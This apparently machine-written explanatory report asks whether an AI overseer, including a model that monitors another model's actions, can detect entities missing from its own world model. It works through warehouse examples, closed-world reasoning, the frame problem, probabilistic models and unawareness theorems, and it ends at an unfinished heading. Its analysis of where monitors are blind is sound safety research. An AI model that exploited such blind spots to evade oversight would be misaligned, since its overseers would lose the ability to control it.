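# Can an AI overseer detect entities missing from its own model of the environment?

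## What it means for an entity to be missing from an overseer's model

An AI overseer is a system that watches an environment or another AI system and can warn, block or intervene. Examples include a program that supervises warehouse robots and a language model that reads another model's proposed actions and blocks the dangerous ones.

An overseer relies on a model of its environment, made up of the individuals, kinds, variables and rules it uses to describe what it watches. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) describes a model as an encoding of a system's relevant properties in formal terms, such as a set of equations, so that inferences in the model correspond to causal relations in the system. A controller needs such an encoding to predict the effects of its own interventions.

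A missing entity is something that exists in the environment but has no counterpart in the overseer's model. Every model has countless missing entities, most of them harmless, such as the bolts in the shelving that a warehouse register leaves out. Which omissions matter depends on what the model is used for. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava et al., 2026) makes the same point about changes in a software agent's environment, which can ruin one strategy and be irrelevant to another. If a folder becomes read-only, for example, only an agent that needs to write there has a problem.

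*RAPid-Learn* (2022), a paper on agents that learn to recover from surprises, defines novelty as new entities, states, predicates and operators that together halt the agent's plan. In this report, an entity is missing if it exists and the overseer's model has no counterpart for it. This definition doesn't require a failure, because a missing entity may not cause one for a long time.

### The warehouse

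Suppose an overseer lists ten robots in its register, R1 to R10, each drawing 2 kW, so its model predicts a total of 20 kW. The power meter reads 22 kW. The residual, which is the difference between the model's predictions and the sensor readings, is 2 kW.

An eleventh robot would explain the reading, but so would a faulty heater on the same circuit or a meter that reads 10% too high. If an eleventh robot is present but runs on its own battery, the meter reads 20 kW and nothing looks wrong.

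| What is in the warehouse | Model predicts | Meter reads | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten robots, sound meter | 20 kW | 20 kW | 0 |
| Ten robots and an eleventh on mains power | 20 kW | 22 kW | 2 kW |
| Ten robots and a faulty heater drawing 2 kW | 20 kW | 22 kW | 2 kW |
| Ten robots, meter reading 10% high | 20 kW | 22 kW | 2 kW |
| Ten robots and an eleventh on its own battery | 20 kW | 20 kW | 0 |
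| An eleventh robot on mains power while R4 stands switched off, unrecorded | 20 kW | 20 kW | 0 |

The overseer can rule out some explanations by switching off all ten listed robots. If the meter reads 10% high, the reading will drop to zero. If an eleventh robot or a heater is drawing power, or the meter always reads 2 kW too high, the reading will be 2 kW, so the test can't distinguish among these three explanations.

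*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) provides notation that fits the battery case. It writes the state of the world as *w* and the agent's observation as *x* = P(*w*), where P stands for the sensors and any processing between the world and the agent. The power meter gives *x* = 20 both for ten robots and for ten robots plus one on a battery, so any rule whose only input is that reading must give the same output in both cases. The paper calls this imperceptible novelty, meaning something new in the world that produces no new observation. The bad meter is an example of what it calls faux novelty, a strange observation of an unchanged world.

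A camera above the floor would change P and might show the battery robot at once. Whether an overseer can detect a missing entity therefore depends on its sensors as well as its model.

### Closed and open worlds

The register contains no line for an eleventh robot, and an overseer needs some rule for what to make of that.

The closed-world assumption is the rule that anything the model neither lists nor implies is false or absent. Under this rule, "there is an eleventh robot" counts as false because nothing in the register supports it.

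The open-world assumption treats anything the model neither lists nor implies as unknown, so the same ten lines do not settle whether the eleventh robot exists.

Both names come from database theory, where Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, pointed out that the closed rule assumes complete knowledge of the domain. The closed rule has also been used in attempts to solve the frame problem, the difficulty of stating in logic everything that an action leaves unchanged. The open rule avoids falsely denying that an entity exists, but it does not indicate that anything is missing, because an eleventh robot, a twelfth and any other unlisted entity are all equally unknown.

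*Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981) describes two companion assumptions about individuals. Domain closure is the assumption that the individuals in the database are all and only the ones that exist, which the eleventh robot violates. Unique names is the assumption that individuals with different names are different individuals, which fails when one robot is entered twice, as R3 and R8.

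### Four ways of being missing

The simplest case is an unlisted individual of a known kind. The eleventh robot, R11, is the same make as the other ten. The model already records a power draw and a speed limit for each listed robot, so adding an entry for R11 repairs it.

A delivery drone that recharges from the warehouse supply would be an individual of a kind missing from the overseer's model. Adding it to the register would do little good, because the model cannot represent that the drone flies or that rules about aisles do not constrain where it goes.

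A model can also lack a cause or variable while listing every individual correctly. The warehouse model calculates total power by multiplying the number of robots by 2 kW, so it leaves out temperature. On a cold morning, each robot might draw an extra 0.2 kW to warm its battery, and the meter would read 22 kW even with no unlisted robot in the building. Gansch and Adee give an astronomical example. An observer has a model of a universe with two planets, and past experience supports it. Then a third planet's gravity makes the two planets move in ways that contradict the model. The observer has to add another source of gravity to the model, because better measurements of the first two planets will not fix its predictions.

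Finally, the model can merge two entities into one or lose track of one. Suppose two of the ten robots carry the same tag, and the tracking software records them as a single R7 that moves improbably fast. Or suppose R7 goes behind a shelf and the software deletes it. In both cases the model has nine robots instead of ten. It predicts 18 kW, the meter reads 20 kW, and the residual is again 2 kW. *Unifying Logic and Probability*, a review of probabilistic models for AI, notes that real objects "seldom wear unique identifiers". A system that works from pixels or text has to infer which objects exist, and it can lose one if it infers wrongly.

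These ways overlap. The faulty heater is a cause missing from the power sum, and it is also a kind of object the register has no place for. The third planet is a missing cause too, but it is an unlisted individual of a familiar kind. In practice, the cases differ in how the model is repaired, which can mean adding a new entry, kind or variable, or splitting or restoring an old entry.

*Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) presents a different classification, a hierarchy from SAIL-ON, a US defence research programme on novelty. Its eight levels are objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events, and each covers new classes, attributes or representations. The hierarchy divides kinds and causes more finely than the fourfold division does, since a change in another agent's goals has its own level. But it has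 no obvious level for merged tracks, or for an eleventh robot identical to the other ten, which brings no new class or attribute.

### Noticing, saying what it is, and acting well

The call for proposals behind that programme, DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty* (2019), was for systems that could identify novel situations, characterize them, and act appropriately and effectively. A system that succeeds at one of these tasks may still fail at the next.

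Noticing, in the warehouse, means registering that 22 kW does not fit. It requires no idea of the reason.

Saying what is missing means choosing among the eleventh robot, the heater and the meter, or at least describing the thing well enough to be useful. Industrial engineers split this task further. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a standard vocabulary from the International Federation of Automatic Control, uses "isolation" for finding a fault's kind and location and "identification" for finding its size and how it changes over time.

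*AI Autonomy* (2022) defines the characterization of a novel object as a description based on the agent's existing knowledge, and concludes that the agent must already have a great deal of it. A common engineering method also depends on prior knowledge. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) describes a method in which engineers tell faults apart with a bank of signals, one for each fault, so someone has to list the faults beforehand.

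Acting well is the task that matters to the people on the warehouse floor, and it depends only loosely on the other two. An overseer that stops the ten robots and sends a person to look may act well without explaining the extra 2 kW. An overseer with the wrong explanation can make things worse. Suppose it wrongly concludes that the meter reads 10% high and divides every reading by 1.1, which turns 22 kW into 20 kW. This removes the residual that was evidence of the eleventh robot, while that robot keeps driving.

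The overseer can send a stop command to R1 through R10, but it has no address for an eleventh robot, R11. Cutting the mains supply would stop R11 if it depends on mains power, but not if it has a battery. A steel barrier between the aisles and the walkway protects people in either case, even if the overseer hasn't noticed anything.

### Unawareness and uncertainty

*Probabilistic Unawareness* illustrates the difference between uncertainty and unawareness with a man called Pierre and a house that may be within a kilometre of an airport. In one version, Pierre is uncertain. He considers it possible that an airport is that close and possible that it isn't, so he can estimate the odds or look at a map. In the other version, he is unaware, because the possibility of an airport never occurs to him and he therefore has no question to look up.

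Unawareness, in the strict sense, means lacking the concept of a possibility rather than being uncertain whether it holds. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, calls it "the lack of conception rather than the lack of information". *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) separates failing to attend to something from being unable to conceive of it. Pierre's is the milder case, failing to attend, since he presumably knows what an airport is. An AI overseer can be in either position. Its warehouse model might have a variable for heaters that is never consulted, which resembles Pierre's case, or it might have no such variable, which leaves the overseer unable to conceive of heaters.

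An overseer that doesn't know about an eleventh robot may still be aware that one could exist. If its model treats the number of robots as a variable and gives eleven some probability, the overseer is uncertain rather than unaware. If the model has the variable but fixes it at ten, it can represent an eleventh robot but rules it out. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) distinguishes this kind of overconfidence from unawareness, because an overconfident agent has the possibility in mind.

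A placeholder is an intermediate case. A designer could add an item called "unexplained load" to the power sum, which would represent that something draws current without representing what it is. *Partial Awareness* (2018) describes a similar case, in which an agent has a concept but is unaware of the properties that define it. A separate formal literature addresses whether an agent can know that it is unaware of something.

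The distinction affects how the overseer updates its beliefs. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses: all ten robots are running (20 kW), with probability 0.9, or one is idle (18 kW), with probability 0.1. Meter errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 kW. A reading of 22 kW is then four standard deviations from the first hypothesis and eight from the second. The likelihoods are proportional to e⁻⁸ and e⁻³². Both are tiny, but Bayes' rule uses only their ratio. The probability that all ten robots are running and nothing else is drawing power therefore rises from 0.9 to almost exactly 1, even though the reading should discredit both hypotheses.

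When an entity is missing from the overseer's model, realizability fails. This is the assumption that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses the overseer considers. Updating shifts probability among those hypotheses but never adds new ones. To detect the problem, the overseer has to check separately how badly its best hypothesis fits the data, using a residual test.

### Related terms and measures

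Several research fields study parts of this problem under other names. Open-set recognition means classifying inputs of known classes while rejecting inputs of classes absent from training, as when a warehouse camera labels robots and forklifts but rejects the drone as neither. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Neither is quite the same as detecting a missing entity. R5 in thick smoke may be out of distribution even though the register lists it. A clear picture of the eleventh robot looks just like the training pictures, so the overseer has to count the robots to detect it.

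Missing mass is the probability that the next observation is of a kind not yet seen. If the overseer logs every vehicle at a loading bay, the missing mass is the probability that the next one is of a kind not in the log. It does not measure how many kinds remain unseen.

An omission is something that should be in a record or list but is not. The eleventh robot is an omission from a register that is supposed to cover all robots. A stray cat is also missing from the model, but it is not an omission because nobody meant the register to include cats.

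Detectors make two kinds of error, which *Distributionally Robust Fault Detection Trade-off Design with Prior Fault Information* (2024) describes as unnecessary alarms in normal operation and missed alarms when a fault is present. The false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that a detector flags. If the warehouse overseer raises an alarm only for residuals above 3 kW, it will rarely raise a false alarm, but it will miss the eleventh robot. A threshold of 0.5 kW would catch that robot but also flag many ordinary fluctuations. Some large residuals are rare events that the model already allows for. *NovelCraft* (2022) calls these outliers and distinguishes them from novelties, which suggest that the model needs revising.

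AUROC, a common score for detectors, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, four unfamiliar images and five familiar ones make twenty pairs, and a detector that ranks eighteen of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.9. The score does not give the number of false alarms at a given threshold, which matters to the people who answer the alarms.

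### What different kinds of evidence can show

Proofs in logic, probability and learning theory can show that no method of a given type will detect a certain missing entity, or that some method will. The argument about the battery robot is a small example. Such results apply to a real overseer only as far as it meets their premises, and adding a single camera may make a premise false.

Experiments that measure how often image classifiers, agents and language models detect missing entities need someone who knows what is missing. Boult and colleagues remark that, in general, only an oracle with access to the true state of the world and the full history of experience can determine that something is truly new. In an experiment, the researchers know what is missing because they removed the class or changed the environment themselves. The measured success rates therefore describe omissions the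 researchers thought of making, and may not carry over to others.

Investigations of deployed systems examine unplanned omissions. They can show that a missing entity mattered in practice, and sometimes which sensor or rule was responsible. They are a poor basis for estimating how often entities are missed, because they cover only omissions that somebody discovered, and a robot that never hits anything does not lead to a report.

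## Closed-world reasoning and the frame problem

An overseer that reasons by logic has to work out what each action changes and what it leaves alone. The rules for what stays the same proved surprisingly hard to write down. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this difficulty the frame problem in 1969.

Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, retells an example from McCarthy and Hayes, who wanted to prove that a person who looks up a telephone number and dials it will reach the other party. They wrote axioms for the effects of looking up and dialling, but the proof failed because the axioms did not rule out that looking up a number makes the caller's telephone disappear. So they added what are called frame axioms, in this case stating that looking up a number does not change the caller's possessions or the other person's location.

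### Counting frame axioms

Take a warehouse theory with three actions and four properties.

| Action | Box's location | Box's scan status | Robot's location | Robot's charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a box | changes | frame axiom | changes | changes |
| Scan a box | frame axiom | changes | frame axiom | frame axiom |
| Charge | frame axiom | frame axiom | frame axiom | changes |

The table has seven frame axioms. Each of the five changes needs one more to state that other objects are unaffected, such as that carrying box B1 leaves box B2 where it is. Even this very simple theory of a warehouse therefore needs twelve frame axioms.

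According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, M actions and N properties require almost MN frame axioms, or nearly 100,000 for a hundred actions and a thousand properties. Many of those axioms would also be false in a world with several agents. In Schubert's example, the person being called may leave home while the caller is leafing through the phone book. Likewise, the axiom "scanning B1 leaves B2 where it is" fails if another robot carries B2 off during the scan.

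### One axiom for a box's location

Raymond Reiter's solution replaces the frame axioms with a single axiom for each property. *Actions* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) derives this solution in the situation calculus, a logical language in which a situation is a history of actions. The starting situation is S₀, and do(*a*, *s*) is the situation that results from doing action *a* in situation *s*.

Let carry(*r*, *b*, *p*) be the action in which robot *r* takes box *b* to place *p*. Its effects are that *b* is at *p* and no longer anywhere else. Now assume that nothing else ever changes where a box is. The successor-state axiom for the box's location follows:

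At(*b*, *p*, do(*a*, *s*)) ≡ ∃*r* [*a* = carry(*r*, *b*, *p*)] ∨ [At(*b*, *p*, *s*) ∧ ¬∃*r*∃*q* (*a* = carry(*r*, *b*, *q*) ∧ *q* ≠ *p*)]

In words, box *b* is at place *p* after an action if and only if the action took it there, or it was already there and the action did not take it elsewhere. Suppose R2 scans B1. Scanning does not carry the box anywhere, so B1 is still where it was before. The same reasoning covers charging, and would cover a hundred more actions without any frame axioms.

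The saving comes from the words "only if". An engineer would have written the "if" direction anyway, since it states the effects of carrying. The "only if" direction assumes that the effect axioms cover every condition under which an action changes the property, which Brachman and Levesque call a completeness assumption. If the engineer forgets that the conveyor belt also moves boxes, the theory entails, falsely, that running the belt leaves every box in place, rather than leaving the belt's effect undetermined.

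Brachman and Levesque list "only known actions: no hidden exogenous actions, no unnamed events" as a related limit of the formalism. An exogenous action is one that comes from outside the theory, such as an action by a robot missing from the overseer's model.

### An unlisted robot moves a box

At nine o'clock B1 is on shelf A. During the next five minutes the overseer's log records two actions: R7 carries B2 to the dock, and R3 charges. Applying the axiom twice implies that B1 is still on shelf A. Meanwhile an eleventh robot, R11, has carried B1 to the dock, where a camera reads its label. Since a box can't be in two places at once, the observation contradicts the theory.

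The overseer could notice the discrepancy only because its theory entailed where B1 would be at five past nine. If the theory had effect axioms but no frame axioms, it would not entail any location for B1 at that time, so the camera picture would not contradict it.

But the overseer can't trace the contradiction to R11, because the nine o'clock record may have been wrong, the camera may have misread the label, or R4 may have moved the box without logging it. In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so the overseer has to give up some premise before it can draw any useful conclusion. Neither classical logic nor the theory provides a rule for choosing which one.

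The error came from the log, which omitted R11's trip but which the situation calculus treats as the whole history. The successor-state axiom did not exclude R11, because it refers to "some robot *r*", and R11 could be that robot. If the log had included the trip, the theory would have put B1 at the dock.

Schubert's own example has the same dependence. A room contains a man, a robot and a cat "as the only potential agents". The man walks across the room and the robot carries a box with the cat inside. Neither paints or dyes anything, so the cat is still the same colour. A fourth agent with a paintbrush would invalidate that inference. Schubert says he is mainly concerned with causally insulated, predictable worlds. A warehouse with a loading dock is not insulated, and he sees no uniform way to decide which agents to include when a situation is part of a larger world.

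### Closing the list of robots

So far the theory has left the number of robots open. A domain-closure axiom, here restricted to robots, settles it:

∀*x* [Robot(*x*) → (*x* = R1 ∨ *x* = R2 ∨ … ∨ *x* = R10)]

By the axiom, every robot is one of R1 through R10, so the theory entails that there is no eleventh robot. If an eleventh robot, R11, does exist, an overseer with this axiom wrongly concludes that it doesn't, whereas an overseer without the axiom would just not know about it. Evidence can't correct this mistake within the theory, because adding a sighting that only R11 could explain makes the theory inconsistent, and the theory still entails that R11 does not exist.

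Domain closure can also make the overseer blame the wrong robot. Suppose the overseer has only two camera pictures showing B1 in different places, rather than a complete log. The successor-state axiom entails that some robot carried B1, and domain closure entails that it was one of the ten. If tracking data place R1 to R9 elsewhere at the time, the theory entails that R10 carried it. The overseer then stops R10, while R11, which actually moved B1, keeps driving.

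Schubert counts this kind of backward inference as a strength. In one of his examples, an object can break only if the robot drops it, so if an object is broken, the robot must have dropped it. The inference can fail if the list of possible causes is incomplete.

If we remove the domain-closure axiom but keep the successor-state axiom, and the tracking data rule out all ten robots, the theory entails that a robot other than R1 to R10 carried the box. This is a proof that a missing individual exists, and it requires a closed list of causes and an open list of individuals. If a person with a trolley moved the box, the proof is still valid, but its premise that only robots move boxes is false, and the overseer looks for a robot that doesn't exist.

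### The closed-world assumption and circumscription

In the formal version of Reiter's closed-world assumption, if the theory does not entail a simple statement about named things, such as "B1 is at the dock", the overseer adds the statement's negation. R11 has no name in the theory, so this doesn't exclude R11's existence unless it is combined with domain closure.

The rule fails when the overseer has partial information. Suppose a blurred picture shows that either R1 or R2 carried B1. The theory entails neither "R1 carried B1" nor "R2 carried B1", so the rule adds the negation of each, and the result contradicts the picture.

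McCarthy's circumscription avoids this. The designer picks certain predicates, and the overseer accepts whatever is true in every world where those predicates apply to as few things as the facts permit. The blurred picture allows two such worlds, one where only R1 carried the box and one where only R2 did, so the overseer concludes that exactly one of them carried it and leaves open which.

To handle change, the designer can write a rule that a box stays put through an action unless it is abnormal with respect to that action, and then minimize abnormality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, researchers wanted a method like this because classical logic is monotonic, so new premises never remove old conclusions. Classical logic therefore cannot express a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions. Under circumscription, a new fact can remove an old conclusion, so when the camera finds B1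 at the dock, the theory gains an exception and stays consistent.

That tolerance makes missing entities harder to detect. The overseer may conclude only that B1 behaved abnormally while R3 was charging, which explains the camera picture without an eleventh robot. The evidence then goes unnoticed in the exception list unless someone has arranged for unexplained exceptions to raise an alarm.

Minimizing can also produce unwarranted conclusions when information is missing. In Schubert's example, a robot drops an object, and the theory includes the rule that fragile things break but no information on whether this object is fragile. Under circumscription, it follows that the object doesn't break and therefore wasn't fragile. The Yale shooting problem is another difficulty. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires at a victim. In the expected outcome, the only abnormal change is the victim's death.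 But an outcome in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and the victim survives is just as minimal, so the theory can't settle whether the victim dies.

### Obstacles and indirect effects

Two related problems produce similar surprises. One, the qualification problem, is that nobody can list every condition an action needs in order to succeed. R3 can carry B1 if it has charge and stands next to the box, unless a wheel has come off, there is ice on the floor, or someone has bolted the box to the shelf. The usual remedy is to assume that no such obstacle exists without evidence of one. This is closed-world reasoning about obstacles, and one obstacle it would assume absent is R11 parked across the aisle.

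The ramification problem is that actions have indirect effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard and has to update the position of a spoon in the cup. Suppose B1 sits on a pallet in the warehouse and R3 carries the pallet to the dock. The successor-state axiom above covers only actions that carry B1 itself, so the theory entails that B1 is still on shelf A.

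The camera then shows B1 at the dock, just as it did when R11 moved B1. This time the model contains every robot, box and pallet but lacks a rule. Such a contradiction is strong evidence that the model is wrong somewhere, but only weak evidence that an entity is missing.

### Deciding what is relevant

Logicians now have workable solutions to the technical frame problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes as "more-or-less solved". Philosophers took up a broader problem under the same name. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* introduces it with three robots, each of which has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon.

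The first robot pulls the wagon out, and the bomb comes with it. The robot had the information that the bomb was on the wagon but didn't infer that moving the wagon would move the bomb. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. It deduces that pulling the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off while it is working out how many times the wheels will turn. The third robot sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant. It is still adding to its list of things to ignore when the bomb explodes.

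The philosopher Jerry Fodor described the frame problem as how a program could determine which beliefs to re-evaluate after an action. In his view, anything might turn out to be relevant, so no boundary drawn in advance is safe. One reply is that people overlook consequences too, and a machine with limited time may reasonably do the same. Fodor answers that this leaves open where to draw the boundary. Engineers mostly use what Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, which changes the entries that an action affects and leaves the rest of the database alone. Schubert argues that the strategy is logically sound if the theory lists every action that can cause a given change, but this condition is again the completeness assumption.

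Dennett's problem differs from that of a missing entity because all three of his robots had the bomb in their databases. An overseer could judge relevance perfectly and still have no entry for R11. Once camera data contradict the theory, the overseer faces both problems, because it must then answer Fodor's question of which of its thousands of stored facts to doubt.

Fodor made another argument that bears more directly on what a model leaves out. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Turning the refrigerator off then changes a property of every particle in the universe. The default assumption that most actions leave most things unchanged is therefore reasonable only if the objects and properties are chosen sensibly, and logic doesn't supply that choice. The designer of a warehouse overseer makes that choice before the overseer has observed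 anything.

### Leaving the world open

The simplest way to avoid false denials is not to treat a missing record as proof of absence. Payne, Tamma and Daga (2026), in *Discoverable Agent Knowledge*, describe a medical agent that queries a database for contraindications between two drugs and gets an empty result. A treatment plan that relies on there being no contraindication is unsound unless the table is complete.

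The drawback is that an open-world overseer could never report that an aisle is clear, since aisle 4 could contain any number of robots even if the overseer's list of robots there were empty.

If the overseer consistently treats its information as possibly incomplete, it also can't know where box B1 is, because B1 could have moved without the log recording it. The camera picture from the dock then contradicts nothing the overseer believes. It no longer holds the false belief, but it also no longer makes the prediction that exposed the unlisted robot.

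### Closing part of the world

A compromise is to close the world only where someone has grounds for it. Payne and colleagues describe local closure for particular predicates, which a publisher of data can declare through completeness statements. For the warehouse, one such statement might be that R3 and R7 are the only robots in aisle 4:

∀*x* [(Robot(*x*) ∧ In(*x*, aisle 4)) → (*x* = R3 ∨ *x* = R7)]

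A designer could justify local closure, the assumption that the overseer's list of robots in aisle 4 is complete, if the aisle had a single gate that counted everything passing through. The overseer would leave the number of robots open elsewhere in the building. With local closure, it can conclude that aisle 4 is clear once R3 and R7 have left. Contradictions also become more informative, because if a third robot turned up in aisle 4, a technician could start by checking that one assumption and that one gate.

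The statement is still only as reliable as the person or sensor behind it. Payne and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own scheme, which assumes accurate and current metadata. Where data may be noisy or hostile, they would rely only on trusted or independently certified sources. If R11 came in through a gap in the shelving, the overseer would deny that it was in aisle 4 as confidently as under full domain closure. One way to check such a claim is to estimate statistically how many items a database lacks.

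Their framework includes a second measure, which tests for missing concepts. An agent lists the concepts its task requires, and the score is the fraction that the database's vocabulary contains or can define. If the agent lists twenty concepts and the database covers eighteen, the score is 0.9 and the agent can name the two that are absent. The measure can detect a gap in the database only if the agent has listed the concept, so a concept missing from both the list and the database does not lower the score.

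### A probability for how many objects exist

All of these logical approaches treat the eleventh robot as impossible or as one unknown among many. A probabilistic model can assign a probability to its existence. *BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced a language for defining probabilities over worlds with different and unbounded numbers of objects.

BLOG's standard example is an urn with an unknown number of balls, each blue or green with equal probability. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour with a 20% chance of error, and puts it back. In *Introduction to BLOG Syntax*, a single line of the model gives the number of balls a Poisson distribution with mean 6, so there is about a 4% chance of more than ten balls and no upper limit. In *BLOG*, a set of slides on the language, Ferris lists the questions to answer from the draws, which are how many balls the urn holds and whether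 the same ball came up twice. The second question matters for tracking. An overseer with such a model could weigh whether two sightings of R7 were of two different robots.

In the power meter example, suppose the ten listed robots each draw 2 kW, and the designer gives the number of unlisted robots a Poisson distribution with mean 0.1. Before any reading, the probability of no unlisted robots is about 90%, and the probability of exactly one is about 9%. The meter then reads 22 kW, with a standard deviation of 0.5 kW. One unlisted robot also drawing 2 kW would fit that reading exactly. With none or two, the reading would be four standard deviations off, making it only e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003, times as likely as with one. The probability of exactly one unlisted robot rises to 99.7%.

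With a distribution over how many robots exist, the reading that misled the ten-robot overseer leads this one to the eleventh.

But the result depends on which kinds of object the model includes. Suppose the extra 2 kW actually comes from a heater. A model that includes robots but not heaters still assigns a 99.7% probability to an unlisted robot, which is wrong. If the designer adds a 10% prior chance of one 2 kW heater, the same reading gives a probability of about 53% for the heater and 47% for the robot. That uncertainty is reasonable, but the overseer reaches it only because the designer thought to include heaters.

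BLOG lets the number of objects vary but fixes their types. The urn model declares colours, balls and draws before inference begins, and no sequence of draws can add a fourth type. A warehouse model with robots, boxes and heaters would therefore classify a delivery drone as one of those three, most likely an unlisted robot, and would then predict that it will stay in the aisles.

A designer could declare a catch-all type for "other things", which would give the "unexplained load" placeholder a probability. But the overseer still couldn't use that type to predict that the unknown entity will fly over a barrier unless the designer had also given "other things" a height. Logics of unawareness address how to express that the list of types is incomplete.

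## Whether an agent can know that it is unaware of something

An overseer that has no concept of a drone can't believe that a drone is present or absent, but it might still believe that its list of entity types is incomplete. Economists and computer scientists have tried since the late 1980s to build logics that describe such an agent. The best-known early result, from *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998), is a proof that the usual mathematical model of knowledge can't represent an agent that lacks a concept.

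### States and knowledge

The usual model starts with a set of states, written Ω. Each state is a full description of one way the world might be, and an event is a set of states. For instance, the event "R4 is in aisle 4" is the set of all states in which R4 is there. For any event E, ¬E is the set of states not in E.

At each state ω the agent considers some set of states possible, written P(ω). It knows an event if the event holds in all of them:

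K(E) = {ω : P(ω) ⊆ E}

K(E) is the set of states at which the agent knows E. This set is also an event, so the agent can know, or fail to know, that it knows E.

Dekel and colleagues illustrate this with a story about Sherlock Holmes's assistant, Watson. At state *a* a man has broken into a house and the dog barks. At state *b* a strange dog has got in and the cat howls. At state *c* there is no intruder and the animals are quiet. Watson draws the right conclusion from a bark or a howl. Holmes would infer from silence that there is no intruder, but Watson infers nothing from it. The sets of states Watson considers possible are therefore P(*a*) = {*a*}, P(*b*) = {*b*} and P(*c*) = {*a*, *b*, *c*}.

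| Statement about the human intruder | Formula | States where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Watson knows there is one | K({*a*}) | *a* |
| He doesn't know | ¬K({*a*}) | *b*, *c* |
| He knows that he doesn't know | K¬K({*a*}) | *b* |
| He doesn't know that he doesn't know | ¬K¬K({*a*}) | *a*, *c* |

State *c* is the only one where Watson neither knows of a human intruder nor knows that he doesn't know. Someone merely uncertain would know that he didn't know. Watson's condition at *c* therefore looks like unawareness, and several economists had suggested modelling unawareness this way.

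The trouble arises with Watson's awareness of his own unawareness. Suppose Watson is unaware of an event if he doesn't know it, doesn't know that he doesn't know it, and so on without end. He is then unaware of the human intruder only at *c*, so his unawareness of the intruder is the event {*c*}. But Watson never knows {*c*}, so "Watson doesn't know {*c*}" holds at all three states, and he knows anything that holds at all three. He therefore knows that he doesn't know {*c*}, which makes him aware of his own unawareness of the intruder. Dekel and colleagues find it quite plausible that Watson knows there is something he is unaware of, but "completely unreasonable" that he is aware of which event it is.

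### Three axioms

They introduce a second operator, U, to exclude such cases. U(E) is the set of states at which the agent is unaware of E. They do not define U further, requiring only that it satisfy three axioms. In the warehouse, let E be the event that a drone is in the building.

- Plausibility, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E): an overseer that is unaware of drones doesn't know that there is one, and doesn't know that it doesn't know.
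- KU introspection, KU(E) = ∅: the overseer never knows that it is unaware of drones in particular.
- AU introspection, U(E) ⊆ UU(E): an overseer that is unaware of drones is also unaware of being unaware of them.

The axioms concern possibilities the agent has failed to foresee. A doctor in the 1940s was unaware of AIDS in this sense. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know, but the question would have made her aware of it.

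### The theorem and its proof

Two more properties are standard. Necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, means that the agent always knows anything that is true in every state, such as "R4 is in aisle 4 or it isn't". Monotonicity means that if E is a subset of F, then K(E) is a subset of K(F), so an agent that knows R4 is in aisle 4 also knows that R4 is in the building. Any K that comes from a set of possible states P(ω) has both properties.

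Theorem 1 assumes the three axioms. It states that under necessitation U(E) = ∅ for every E, so the agent is never unaware of anything. Under monotonicity, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(F) for every E and F, so an agent that is unaware of anything knows nothing at all. The proof is short:

1. U(E) ⊆ UU(E), by AU introspection.
2. UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E), by plausibility applied to the event U(E) in place of E.
3. KU(E) = ∅ by KU introspection, so ¬KU(E) = Ω, and the right-hand side of line 2 is ¬K(Ω).
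4. Therefore U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω). Wherever the agent is unaware of E, it fails to know Ω.
5. Necessitation makes ¬K(Ω) empty, so U(E) is empty.
6. If monotonicity holds instead, K(F) ⊆ K(Ω) for every F, because every event is a subset of Ω. Hence ¬K(Ω) ⊆ ¬K(F), and U(E) ⊆ ¬K(F).

The argument depends mainly on line 3. "The overseer doesn't know that it is unaware of drones" and "R4 is in aisle 4 or it isn't" both hold at every state, so they correspond to the same event, Ω. An overseer that knows the second must also know the first, but the axioms don't allow an overseer that is unaware of drones to know the first.

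One way out is to give up both necessitation and monotonicity. Dekel and colleagues construct a three-state example in which the agent satisfies all three axioms and, at *c*, is unaware of something but still knows something. However, the agent is also aware of Ω at *c* without knowing it. They consider this unacceptable, because anyone who is aware of a statement should at least know that it implies itself. They call this requirement weak necessitation, ¬U(E) ⊆ K(Ω).

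Theorem 2 states that if weak necessitation is added to the three axioms, then U(E) = U(F) ⊆ ¬K(G) for all events E, F and G. This means that an agent that is unaware of one event is unaware of every event and knows nothing. Line 4 above gives U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω), and the contrapositive of weak necessitation gives ¬K(Ω) ⊆ U(F). Together these give U(E) ⊆ U(F) for any two events, so all events have the same U. Plausibility gives U(G) ⊆ ¬K(G), and since U(E) = U(G), it follows that U(E) ⊆ ¬K(G).

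Both theorems depend on two assumptions that define a "standard" model. The first is that every state is a real possibility, in which each statement is either true or false. The second is that knowledge and awareness of a statement depend only on the set of states where it is true. Under these assumptions, a designer can't represent an overseer that lacks the concept of a drone by listing states with and without drones and declaring the overseer unaware of the difference.

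The theorems leave open whether an agent can suspect that it is unaware of something. Under KU introspection, an agent can't know that it is unaware of a specific event E. But K and U apply only to specific events, so the notation can't express "there is some event of which I am unaware".

### Objections to the theorem
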